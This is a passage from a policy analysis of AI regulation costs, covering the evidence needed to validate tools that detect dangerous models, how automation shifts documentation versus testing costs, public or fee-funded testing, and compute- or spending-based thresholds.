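The accuracy condition could be the hardest to meet. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, testers would have to run it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and have it catch every one. There should not be that many dangerous models before the rule begins. Testers could create variants of a few models, but 300 similar variants would be weaker evidence than 300 different models.

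A final start date, like the one in the Commission's 2025 proposal for high-risk systems, would prevent an endless wait.

O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that firms using approved tools properly could face fewer inspections, or that regulators could presume these firms comply. Such a presumption would be dangerous with tools like those Tao and colleagues examined, because a report that barely covered robustness could give a firm legal protection. The proposal would deny protection to firms that mislead the tool, and regulators would first have to be confident that the tool worked.

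### Does automation favour paper?

AI may reduce the cost of preparing documents sooner than the cost of running tests, which would make tests look even more expensive by comparison. The table applies assumed savings to the illustrative costs for one frontier model.

| Component | Cost now | Assumed saving | Cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | $430,000 | 90% | $43,000 |
| Running automated evaluations | $110,000 | None | $110,000 |
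| Evaluation staff | $390,000 | 80% | $78,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | $600,000 | 50% | $300,000 |
| Outside audit | $700,000 | 30% | $490,000 |
| Human trial | $1,900,000 | None | $1,900,000 |

The tests together now cost nearly nine times as much as the documents, and afterwards they would cost 67 times as much. But their total cost would fall from $3.7 million to about $2.9 million, so a developer would save less by avoiding them. The objection is therefore right that tests would look more expensive relative to documents, but wrong about how much firms would gain from weaker rules. For a CV screener, the cost of testing might fall as quickly as the cost of paperwork, because software can generate and compare thousands of CVs.

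Cheaper documents could also weaken planning duties, which work partly because managers have to think about their risks while writing the plan. If an AI agent writes the plan in minutes, the firm may learn nothing, and a regulator can no longer take a detailed plan as a sign of effort. Andrade and Zarra worry that technical documentation will become a "paper tiger" if authorities lack qualified staff. Regulators might ease that problem by using AI to read the files, but this wouldn't give them the results of tests that firms never ran.

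Triggers could make the imbalance worse. If legislators attached one to every duty, the documentation duties would probably start first and the tests that need people would start last or never. Governments could counter this by paying to automate tests instead of forms. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest subsidised computing for developers of compliance tools, public data sets, and advance commitments to buy tools that work.

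### Who should pay for the tests?

A government can also run the tests itself. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models at public expense. If eight developers each released four models a year, and every test except the human trial were repeated for each model, the full programme would cost roughly $70 million a year. By the break-even method, it would be worth its cost if it lowered the yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster by 0.7 percentage points.

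Public testing would remove most of the direct cost from the firms' side of the estimate and stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, though they would still face delays and worry about their secrets. The government would pay instead, and legislators may cut that funding more readily, as California's may have done with the state division planned in SB 1047.

A fee on developers would avoid that. Even if each of the eight had only $500 million in annual revenue, $70 million would be 1.75% of their combined revenue, and most of them probably earn far more. For smaller firms, a public body could build a standard set of test CVs once and let every maker use it. If that cost €1 million and 1,000 firms used it, each firm's share would be €1,000. Makers could train their software to pass a published set, so the body would have to keep some of the CVs secret and replace them regularly.

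Limiting duties to large developers is simpler, and the frontier laws already do it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but says they may be the only workable ones until governments can evaluate AI systems well themselves. It calls the risk that some companies do unintended paperwork "practically negligible". That argument is convincing for a duty to register a model, but not for tests that could add more than a third to the cost of a $10 million model.

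Thresholds based on training compute are also becoming less reliable. Newer reasoning models gain much of their ability from computing after training, so some experts prefer thresholds based on a company's total spending on AI research or computing. A spending threshold would still miss a small developer with a dangerous model, but it would make cost forecasts more accurate because officials could list the companies covered instead of guessing how many there are.
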